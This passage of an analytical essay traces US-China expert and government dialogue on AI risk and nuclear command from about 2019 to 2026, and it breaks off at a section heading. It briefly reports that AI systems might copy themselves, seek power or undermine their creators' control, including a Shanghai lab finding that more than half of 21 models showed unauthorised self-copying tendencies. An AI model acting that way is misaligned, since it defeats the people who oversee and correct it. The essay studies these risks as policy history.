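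Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considered these the dialogue's most valuable papers. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand the technology's faults, they will expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut corners to keep up. The memos showed that the other side understood these faults. Meserole said this helped participants argue against people who wanted to rush military AI into service, but he did not name any official who changed course.

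The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident or an unintended escalation, and she designed them so that nobody could tell which country was at fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Even the first scenarios included nuclear weapons, which proved easier to discuss hypothetically. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said the exercises taught him that AI could give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainty that leads to escalation. He remembered almost everyone insisting on keeping humans in charge.

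The teams kept finding that they used the same terms differently, so they began a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The result, published that August, consists of parallel glossaries, one by each team, though China Daily later called it a shared glossary that gave both sides a common framework. The 2008 nuclear glossary had gone further by including some common definitions. According to Dong Ting of Tsinghua, comparing definitions of a phrase such as "meaningful human control" showed where the two sides saw different risks, and agreement was not the main aim. The teams turned to AI risks in February 2025, when they proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*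 (2025).

The experts announced some substantive agreement shortly before the official talks. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings on 5 April 2024, reported a common understanding that humans must control and take responsibility for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts also agreed that weapons that use AI should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war.

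They agreed much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities at most intellectual tasks. Many American fears about loss of control concern such systems. Hass had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Lu said he personally did not believe the current technical path would lead there. Dong suggested that Chinese investors, who want quick returns, push companies towards practical products. Xiao added that scientists in China argue fiercely about the question. After more than five years, the dialogue had produced shared beliefs about the danger of automated weapons but not about where AI was heading.

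This may partly reflect who attended. According to a critical commentary in the online journal China-US Focus, most participants in unofficial AI talks were foreign policy and military professionals, and few were technical experts or people from industry. Such a group is better placed to discuss nuclear command than to judge whether a trained model might resist correction.

Participants differ in how much they claim for the dialogue. Kahl told the January 2025 audience that human control over nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks, and that he was proud the presidents had "endorsed this principle". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the meetings, credited the glossary with preparing the way. Xiao said more modestly that the experts had built trust among themselves but that tension between the governments had limited their progress.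 In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that unofficial talks can never claim better access than official ones. He hoped they could supply ideas that busy officials had no time to develop and that governments could disown.

### The scientists' dialogues

AI researchers started a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in October 2023. The research group FAR.AI organised the first with a centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, at a country house near Oxford (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists among the signatories of the meeting's statement Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have each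 won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

These scientists discussed loss of control directly. In Beijing in March 2024, they recommended red lines for AI development, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They met again in Venice that September to work out how to enforce them. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that their first proposal was that countries prepare for emergencies involving advanced AI. In their statement, quoted by Futurism, they warned that losing human control of these systems could be catastrophic "for all of humanity".

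On these questions the group is closer to Haas's epistemic community than the Brookings–Tsinghua teams are, because its members share technical training, causal beliefs and a policy aim. But their agreement is weak evidence that dialogue persuaded them. Yao and Zhang signed the first statement after a three-day meeting, so they were probably worried before they arrived. The organisers wanted leading scientists who would discuss catastrophic risk, and such people were likely to have an opinion about it already.

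Some of the Chinese members had good access to government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who attended the Venice meeting, chaired an expert committee that advised the science ministry on AI governance. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to praise his teaching and research, though the letter was not about AI safety. The scientists' warnings may have reached senior leaders through these connections, but the connections alone do not show that they did.

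DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that experts with close ties to both governments also met in Thailand in the week of the Geneva talks. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics for the two governments. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two, one of which was nuclear risk. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Thirteen people, many of them Kimmel's own contacts, are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that people who spend time in friendly expert meetings expect more of governments than people who have negotiated for one.

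### Bletchley and Woodside

On 18 October 2023, the day the scientists' first meeting opened near Oxford, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called on developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control, and on major countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI. It also opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' development, a reference to American restrictions on chips. Xue's committee had used nearly the same phrase about human control in a set of ethical norms in September 2021. The scientists' dialogue therefore cannot have introduced the phrase to China, and Xue may well have brought it to the dialogue.

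Two weeks later, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, and China and the United States signed the closing declaration. It said that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. This went well beyond the Initiative's general phrase. But the British hosts had led the drafting and 28 countries signed, so China risked little by signing and would have looked bad if it had stayed away.

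On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts from the two countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, described how hard American officials had worked to get that far in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk interview from May 2026. He said Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder" because it resented export controls and saw the subject as part of a competition. "Whether we wore them down or won them over," he said, the leaders eventually discussed it.

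Gewirtz did not choose between the two, but the reasons he gave point towards interest and reputation. He said Chinese officials realised that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and that they had little to lose by agreeing to talk. Officials could have agreed for these reasons without becoming more afraid of AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had prepared the proposal in a series of meetings with his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, the foreign minister. In a Los Angeles Times article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he said he believed that Xi and Wang had been convinced in principle that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans. His account carries some weight because he was present, but he was describing his own diplomacy and could see only what two experienced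 politicians chose to show him. Neither he nor Gewirtz credited the unofficial talks with this change.

### One day in Geneva

American and Chinese officials met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. He brought officials from the ministries responsible for science, planning and industry, as well as from the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

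The two governments' readouts agree on little beyond courtesies. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said that AI systems must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and that the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, but it did not specify what misuse. The Chinese readout, as reported in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), criticized American "restrictions and repression" and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. The Chinese summary also said that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities. Neither readout mentioned loss of control or nuclear weapons.

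Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed the American worry about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Six months earlier, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about problems of control. Its officials may have accepted wording in England that they did not believe, or the foreign ministry may have known little about what the science ministry had signed, although the science ministry had people in Geneva too. In either case, Chinese officials did not maintain the position before a different audience, which is what one would expect of mimicking or social influence.

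The dismissal may also have been a bargaining position. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese side tried to reverse American limits on technology and proposed joint research projects. The Americans had come to discuss only risk and safety, and Chhabra later said that the talks were not a venue for negotiating technology protection. If Chinese officials had agreed that AI was extremely dangerous, they might have seemed to accept Washington's reason for restricting chips. Sullivan said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that the Chinese officials were as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in AGI, as they claimed.

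American expectations had also been uneven. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore, described a meeting of mid-level officials for which both governments had set a low bar. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Before the meeting, one US official told reporters that Washington wanted to explore whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

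Two years later, in the podcast with Edelman, Hass called the session "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had come with different ideas about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass was at Brookings at the time, so this is a well-informed outsider's judgement, but it fits what the participants told the newspaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also concluded that the session made no meaningful progress. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan admitted that it produced no significant results, but said that holding it was an important step and that the two sides had identified critical risks for further work. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre called it "a cautious but meaningful step".

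If Hass is right about the preparation, five years of expert meetings had done little to prepare the officials for each other. The Brookings article of April 2024 had suggested that they discuss human oversight of military AI, deepfake videos in elections, help with dangerous pathogens, and attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids. None of these topics appears in either readout. Officials may have discussed some of them, but the Chinese delegation evidently did not share the Chinese experts' willingness to talk about such risks. The officials did not repeat the session during Biden's term.

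### Chinese policy at home in 2024

Two domestic documents from the months after Geneva show how far concern about AI had spread inside the Chinese system. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and the call appeared in a passage on public security, near food safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Party was addressing Chinese officials, so it did not write the passage mainly to please foreigners. But the call was one short clause in a very long decision, which the Party had been drafting since late 2023, and it did not say which dangers the system should address.

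The standards committee TC260 said more in September, when it published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Most of the framework covered familiar problems such as biased data, leaks and illegal content. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, described it to ChinaTalk as "super high level" and very light on what Americans call AI safety. But in one sentence under ethical risks, the committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

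Six months earlier in Beijing, the scientists had included AI systems copying themselves and seeking power among their red lines. Several of that meeting's Chinese signatories advised the government, so the drafters could have taken the ideas from there, but they could as easily have taken them from technical papers, where both were common. The Venice meeting ended only the day before the framework appeared, too late to affect the text. Version 2.0, published a year later, gave more space to loss of control.

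The documents of 2023 and 2024 suggest that Beijing had noticed the risk but had not decided how seriously to take it. The general principle of human control was well established, but the more alarming claim that AI systems might escape that control by themselves appeared in only one sentence of a non-binding technical document, four months after Chinese diplomats dismissed it in Geneva.

### Who should decide to use nuclear weapons

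The November 2024 statement is easier to trace because it concerns a specific idea and both governments had taken positions on it before they agreed.

| Date | Expert talks | American government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | | | Ethical norms say AI must stay under human control |
| October 2022 | | Nuclear Posture Review promises a human in the loop | |
| June 2023 | | Sullivan proposes a global accord | |
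| October 2023 | | | Global Initiative repeats the general principle |
| November 2023 | | No nuclear pledge at Woodside | No nuclear pledge at Woodside |
| April 2024 | Brookings publishes the experts' agreement | | |
| May 2024 | | Supports the principle in Geneva | Does not accept it |
| September 2024 | | Endorses a text from a summit in Seoul | Does not endorse it |
| November 2024 | | Joint statement in Lima | Joint statement in Lima |

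The American government adopted the idea without China's help. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts that in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In June 2023, Sullivan said he would seek a worldwide agreement on the same principle, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Kahl ran Pentagon policy when the review came out, so when he later led the American side of the expert dialogue, he was defending a position his department had already published. Krebs's suspicion that experts may reflect their country's interests applies here, although it does not make the idea less sensible.

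The dialogue covered nuclear weapons before Kahl led it, since Schneider's first scenarios included them. The April 2024 article gives no date for the experts' agreement. The Chinese participants may have agreed before the American review or well after it, so it is impossible to tell whether either side had to persuade the other, or which did so first.

The Chinese government did not follow its experts at first. At a conference in June 2024, about six weeks after Brookings published the experts' agreement, Chhabra disclosed that China had not accepted the American position on nuclear weapons in Geneva, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said at the same conference that Beijing was reluctant to discuss anything that might suggest limits on its growing arsenal. In September, China also did not endorse a text on military AI from an international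 summit in Seoul. Lawfare suggests that the earlier American promise may have made a joint promise less attractive to Beijing, because Washington would give up nothing by signing it.

Two months after Seoul, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn. The next sentence of the American readout says the leaders agreed to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", which closely follows Xi's 2023 Initiative. The readout therefore places an American idea beside a Chinese phrase, which is good evidence that text moved between the governments.

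The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records that when reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing had changed its position, he said he could not "speak to their decision-making". Pressed again, he said only that the two sides had not reached this agreement at Woodside and now had, leaving the reporters to infer the rest. He wrote in 2026 that the agreed sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate agreement with Washington would reveal a difference between Moscow and Beijing.

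The evidence does not show how the Chinese government came to accept the idea. A reader can trace it from the Pentagon's review to Sullivan's negotiations, and separately to the published agreement between Brookings and Tsinghua. There is no account like Timerbaev's of the Soviet foreign ministry to show which official in Beijing took up the idea, what papers that official used and whom they had to overrule. A Tsinghua scholar may have briefed the foreign ministry and helped win the argument. But Sullivan was pressing Wang on the same point throughout, so the statement could have come about in the same form if the experts had never met.

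Kahl is right that the presidents endorsed the experts' principle, since the experts published first, but Kahl does not claim that the experts caused the endorsement. Sun, who works at the institution that hosted the Chinese side, credits the two leaders with the consensus and describes unofficial talks as a supplementary channel.

The timing suggests that something besides argument changed Beijing's mind. The case for human control was no stronger in November than it had been in May or September, but by November Trump had won the American election and Biden was about to leave office. Xi could end his dealings with Biden by acting responsibly, as one of two leaders setting an example for the world, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of many signatories. This is a guess about motives, but it matches the reasons Gewirtz gave for Beijing's earlier agreement to discuss AI.

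China also gave up little. The statement does not provide for inspections, define control or set penalties, and Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Agreeing was still a concession for Beijing, which had refused the same idea twice and had Moscow to consider, but it was small compared with what China gave up under the 1996 test ban.

Accepting this statement also does not mean accepting that AI could escape human control. A general who wants every launch order to come from the leadership has always had reason to keep machines out of the decision, even if they work as intended. The statement also does not rule out using AI elsewhere in nuclear forces, such as to process warnings or track targets. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications would be unrealistic, and that both governments should also consider AI's benefits.

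## Chinese and American positions while official talks were suspended, December 2024–April 2026

In autumn 2024, both governments indicated that a second round of the Geneva talks was likely, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. No second round took place before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI that year or in the first four months of 2026.

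Chinese officials paid more attention to the risk of losing control of AI after government talks stopped, which is rough evidence that the talks were not what made them worry about it. The increase was mainly among regulators, technical institutes and advisers. Top leaders spoke more often about AI risk, but seldom about loss of control. American officials had taken part in the same talks, but the new administration dropped much of its predecessor's language about safety.

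### Warnings from Chinese leaders in 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is executive vice premier, one of China's seven most senior leaders and head of the Party's commission on science and technology. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a very likely but neglected threat, and said that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that senior officials rarely call a specific risk a "gray rhino", and that the term's use in finance has tended to accompany government action.

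Ding was warning about a race between countries, though, not about AI systems escaping control. He was also speaking to foreign ministers and executives, and a warning against racing suited a government that wanted Washington to lift its chip restrictions.

Chinese leaders were also adding AI to plans for officials. On 25 February the government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan, and the new version lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, discussed public security and put AI in the same category as natural disasters and unsafe food. Neither text specifies what harm AI might do. In March, the premier's annual report to the legislature did not discuss AI safety.

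On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. Most of the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is about self-reliance, advanced chips and using AI across the economy. In one passage Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had never used about AI before, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. In the same passage he called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

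ChinaTalk thought Xi's wording was closer to a document that Chinese scientists had handed out at a Paris summit ten weeks earlier than to previous Party statements. The scientists had called for early warnings about AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. If Xi's drafters borrowed from them, an idea from an international meeting had reached the Politburo. But Chinese emergency planners already organised their work on floods and epidemics around monitoring, warning and response, and had added AI to their list of hazards in February, so the drafters may simply have applied familiar vocabulary to AI. They also left out the most distinctive part of the Paris text, the threat to human existence.

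Industry developments probably prompted the session more than foreign warnings did. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that shook stock markets around the world. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* linked the session's timing to DeepSeek's success and growing concern about American technology controls.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said humanity should always control AI. His message had hardly changed since the previous year. The conference's action plan contained 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests and a system for exchanging information about threats, but did not specify who would carry them out.

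Zheng Nanning, the engineer who had lectured the Politburo in April, was more specific. He told the conference that AI was showing an ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it might develop beyond what humans could forecast or control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that he had not spoken publicly about such dangers before. It is not known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. If he did, China's leaders heard about loss of control from a Chinese engineer while no American official was discussing it with them.

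They could also hear about it from foreign scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns that AI could escape human control, visited China that month, apparently for the first time. He met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, and told a vice minister of science and technology that AI must remain under human control. According to the official summaries, the Chinese side replied in general terms about balancing development and safety.

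### Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The clearest change came in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published in September 2025, a year after version 1.0. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the project. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the acknowledgements also list leading laboratories, universities, government-linked technical institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The regulator had sent officials to the Geneva talks, so some of its staff had heard the American case directly. But version 2.0 came out sixteen months after those talks, and its drafters had many other sources.

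| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One sentence, under ethical risks, about a future AI that tries to take control | Comes first in a new appendix of principles, which says humans must "retain the final decision-making authority"; proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" |
| Misuse | Covers biological dangers, in less depth | Warns that "extremist groups and terrorists" could acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; tells developers to keep such data out of training |
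| Open models, which anyone can download and alter | No substantial discussion | Warns that flaws in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* had promoted international cooperation and "broad consensus on a global AI governance system". Version 2.0 added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new focus on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, China Daily reported. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also named extreme risks among the most important additions. Because the regulator published Wang's commentary, his praise is better evidence of how officials wanted people to read the framework than of what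 the framework would achieve.

Counting how often "loss of control" appears in Chinese documents will overestimate the concern about AI escaping, because the phrase has more than one meaning. For example, the framework's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons is about people obtaining dangerous information. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from the Tsinghua team in the dialogue with Brookings, found that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of the term. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they mean by control.

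Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's drafters were writing mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe than Ding's speech in Davos. The regulator released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where Chinese diplomats promoted a different initiative about spreading the use of AI. Version 1.0 had also led to a plan for Chinese technical standards within four months. Both versions came with an official English translation, however, and the drafters of version 2.0 described version 1.0 as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests they had foreign readers in mind too.

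The specialists may have had little power over policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that had grown more cautious about AI rules, while academic debates seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". Within ten days, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. At about the same time, it published guidelines for AI emergencies, which cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no reference in them to loss of control, although TC260 had put human control first among its principles.

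### Low priority for an unlikely disaster

Two publications from November 2025 suggest that much of the Chinese government still gave little weight to the risk of losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes both.

The first was a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI models and helps to set standards. Its researchers ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave medium priority to the risk of chatbots leaking customers' data. They rated the risk of AI becoming self-aware or escaping human control "medium-low" because, although the harm would be very severe, they considered it unlikely in the near term.

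Chinese officials in Geneva had dismissed the subject as academic, but CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Still, an official who agreed with CAICT's ranking could fully accept a Western warning and decide to deal with it later. CAICT focused on dangers it could already measure. In its tests of 15 open-source coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

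The second publication, the government's white paper on arms control, came out three days later. It called for human control of weapons systems and warned that the dangers of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were "increasingly prominent". It did not mention AI in connection with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons, although Framework 2.0 had warned about both kinds of weapon two months earlier. The white paper may have focused on chemicals because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and wanted to draw attention to it. If so, the omissions are little evidence of what officials feared.

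### Xi's speeches of January 2026

Xi gave two relevant speeches in January 2026, both to Chinese officials. On 20 January he spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders about the new five-year plan. Trivium China (2026) reported that, according to Xinhua, the balance between AI development and its security risks featured prominently. The published text, Xi's *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026), gives AI as an example of how China's circumstances were changing, alongside its shrinking population. Xi said that AI was advancing many fields but also brought 潜在隐患, or latent hazards, which he did not specify. State media went further, mentioning AI "loss of control" after a leadership study session, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* noted at the start of February.

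On 30 January the Politburo held a study session on industries of the future, with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". In the full speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), he tells the Politburo which risks to prepare for: technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data.

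Xi was talking about new technologies in general. Most of the speech, which Sinocism translated as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), is about how to develop fields such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026 that Xi's first known use of the term specifically about AI came only that month.

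The January remark is nevertheless some of the best evidence from this period. Xi made it in a closed meeting of his own colleagues, and state media left it out of the summary, so he had nothing to gain from foreigners by saying it. The main doubt is whether the published text matches what he said, because Party editors can revise a speech before it appears. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech on 1 June, four months later, by which time Beijing and Washington had agreed to new talks. The speech then circulated inside the Party. Jishou University's *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026) shows that the university's Party committee studied it as its first item on 12 June.

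Yu's part in the session is harder to interpret. Two months before his lecture, his academy, CAICT, had given loss of control a medium-low priority. Eleven days after the lecture, on 10 February, CAICT released a new version of its AI safety benchmark, the tests it uses to judge models, with an added category for frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT cannot have designed the revision in eleven days, so the work was probably well under way when Yu spoke to the Politburo.

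During 2025, CAICT's published benchmark results narrowed to coding security and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories. By April 2026, CAICT had included loss of control in its plans but had not said when it would publish results.

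### How Chinese scientists built a safety institute

International meetings had their clearest effect on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which eight institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and from Chinese media and Party documents. Singer also organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which may incline him to credit such contacts, but the sequence of events supports his account.

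Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Some of the Chinese scientists who had signed international warnings about AI then wanted China to have one too. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for months to become China's institute. The founders eventually settled on a network, which spared the government from choosing a winner. Canada, France and India had done something similar.

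Four people, including Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, link the association to AI safety discussions both in China and abroad. Yao, who took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Fu, who took part in the Brookings dialogue, publicly presented the association as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models.

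The fourth, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He led the drafting of a July 2024 paper that described AI safety as a global public good. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an international public good, which Concordia AI identifies as the first such statement by the Chinese government. The wording is similar enough that Xi's drafters may have taken it from Xue, but if so, they changed its meaning. Xue's paper was about preventing harm that would cross borders, while Xi was talking about helping poorer countries use AI.

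In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Safety comes before development in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. Much of this resembles what Johnston called mimicking, since China adopted the form other governments were using but left out most of the testing.

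Its members have gained some influence at home, however. In July 2025 an official from the state planning commission publicly confirmed that the government supported the association, and the association ran the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, which will propose which standards China writes. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became its chair, and a CAICT official became one of his deputies. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more practical and included the safety of AI agents and of chatbots that imitate people.

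### Contacts that continued

The suspension is an imperfect test of whether dialogue matters, because only formal government talks had stopped. Unofficial meetings, including those between Chinese and foreign scientists, continued and could have influenced Chinese thinking. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao, Xue, Fu, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that some AI systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Chinese and foreign institutes also held AI crisis workshops in Shanghai that month and in Munich in February 2026.

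The International AI Safety Report was another channel. Bengio led it, Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and a Concordia AI staff member was one of the writers, so Chinese readers could treat it as partly their own. A week after the full report came out in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, the cybersecurity scholar from the Brookings dialogue, published an essay in a Party journal that divided the risks in much the same way, into faults in the technology, misuse, and society's failure to respond. He argued that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. Lu may have relied on the 2024 interim version, since a week left him very little time to absorb the full report. He also knew the subject from his meetings with Americans.

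Some of these ideas reached people who had not been at the meetings. After version 1.0 of the framework appeared, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing quoted Hinton and the scientists' Venice statement in a commentary. It was written for a journal for Chinese security specialists that a government cybersecurity body oversees. This borrowing is traceable, but it shows only that the researchers found the statement useful.

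People could also accept the warning without becoming friendlier to the United States. In an autumn 2025 interview, Li Yan, a director at CICIR, a think tank with close links to China's security services, named loss of control over self-learning AI as one of two global dangers. Li sharply criticized Washington in the rest of the interview, and the foreign authority Li cited on the danger was the UN secretary-general.

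Ideas also spread through companies' documents and products. When CAICT asked 17 Chinese companies how they were keeping voluntary safety promises, it referred them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. In its own experiments, the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that more than half of 21 models showed some tendency to copy themselves without permission. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly across China. Within weeks the industry ministry, the national emergency response centre and the Ministry of State Security had issued warnings about it. They were mainly worried about leaks, malicious add-ons and misinformation, but agencies with no part in any dialogue were now thinking about AI systems that act on their own.

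Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers an explanation that does not depend on foreign contact. In the DigiChina discussion of July 2026, she wrote that Chinese decision makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind American ones. As the gap narrowed, she argued, the danger became a domestic matter, and Beijing also had more reason to look responsible to foreign customers. Her explanation fits the rise in attention after DeepSeek, but it does not account for the sentence on loss of control in version 1.0, which TC260 published four months before R1.

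The official talks had also consisted of only one unproductive day in Geneva. That day could not have had much effect, so suspending the talks could not have changed much, and any effect it did have might have taken a year or more to appear in a technical document. Chinese attention to loss of control did not depend on continuing government talks, but the record of these seventeen months does not show whether better or more frequent talks would have increased it.

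### The American change of direction

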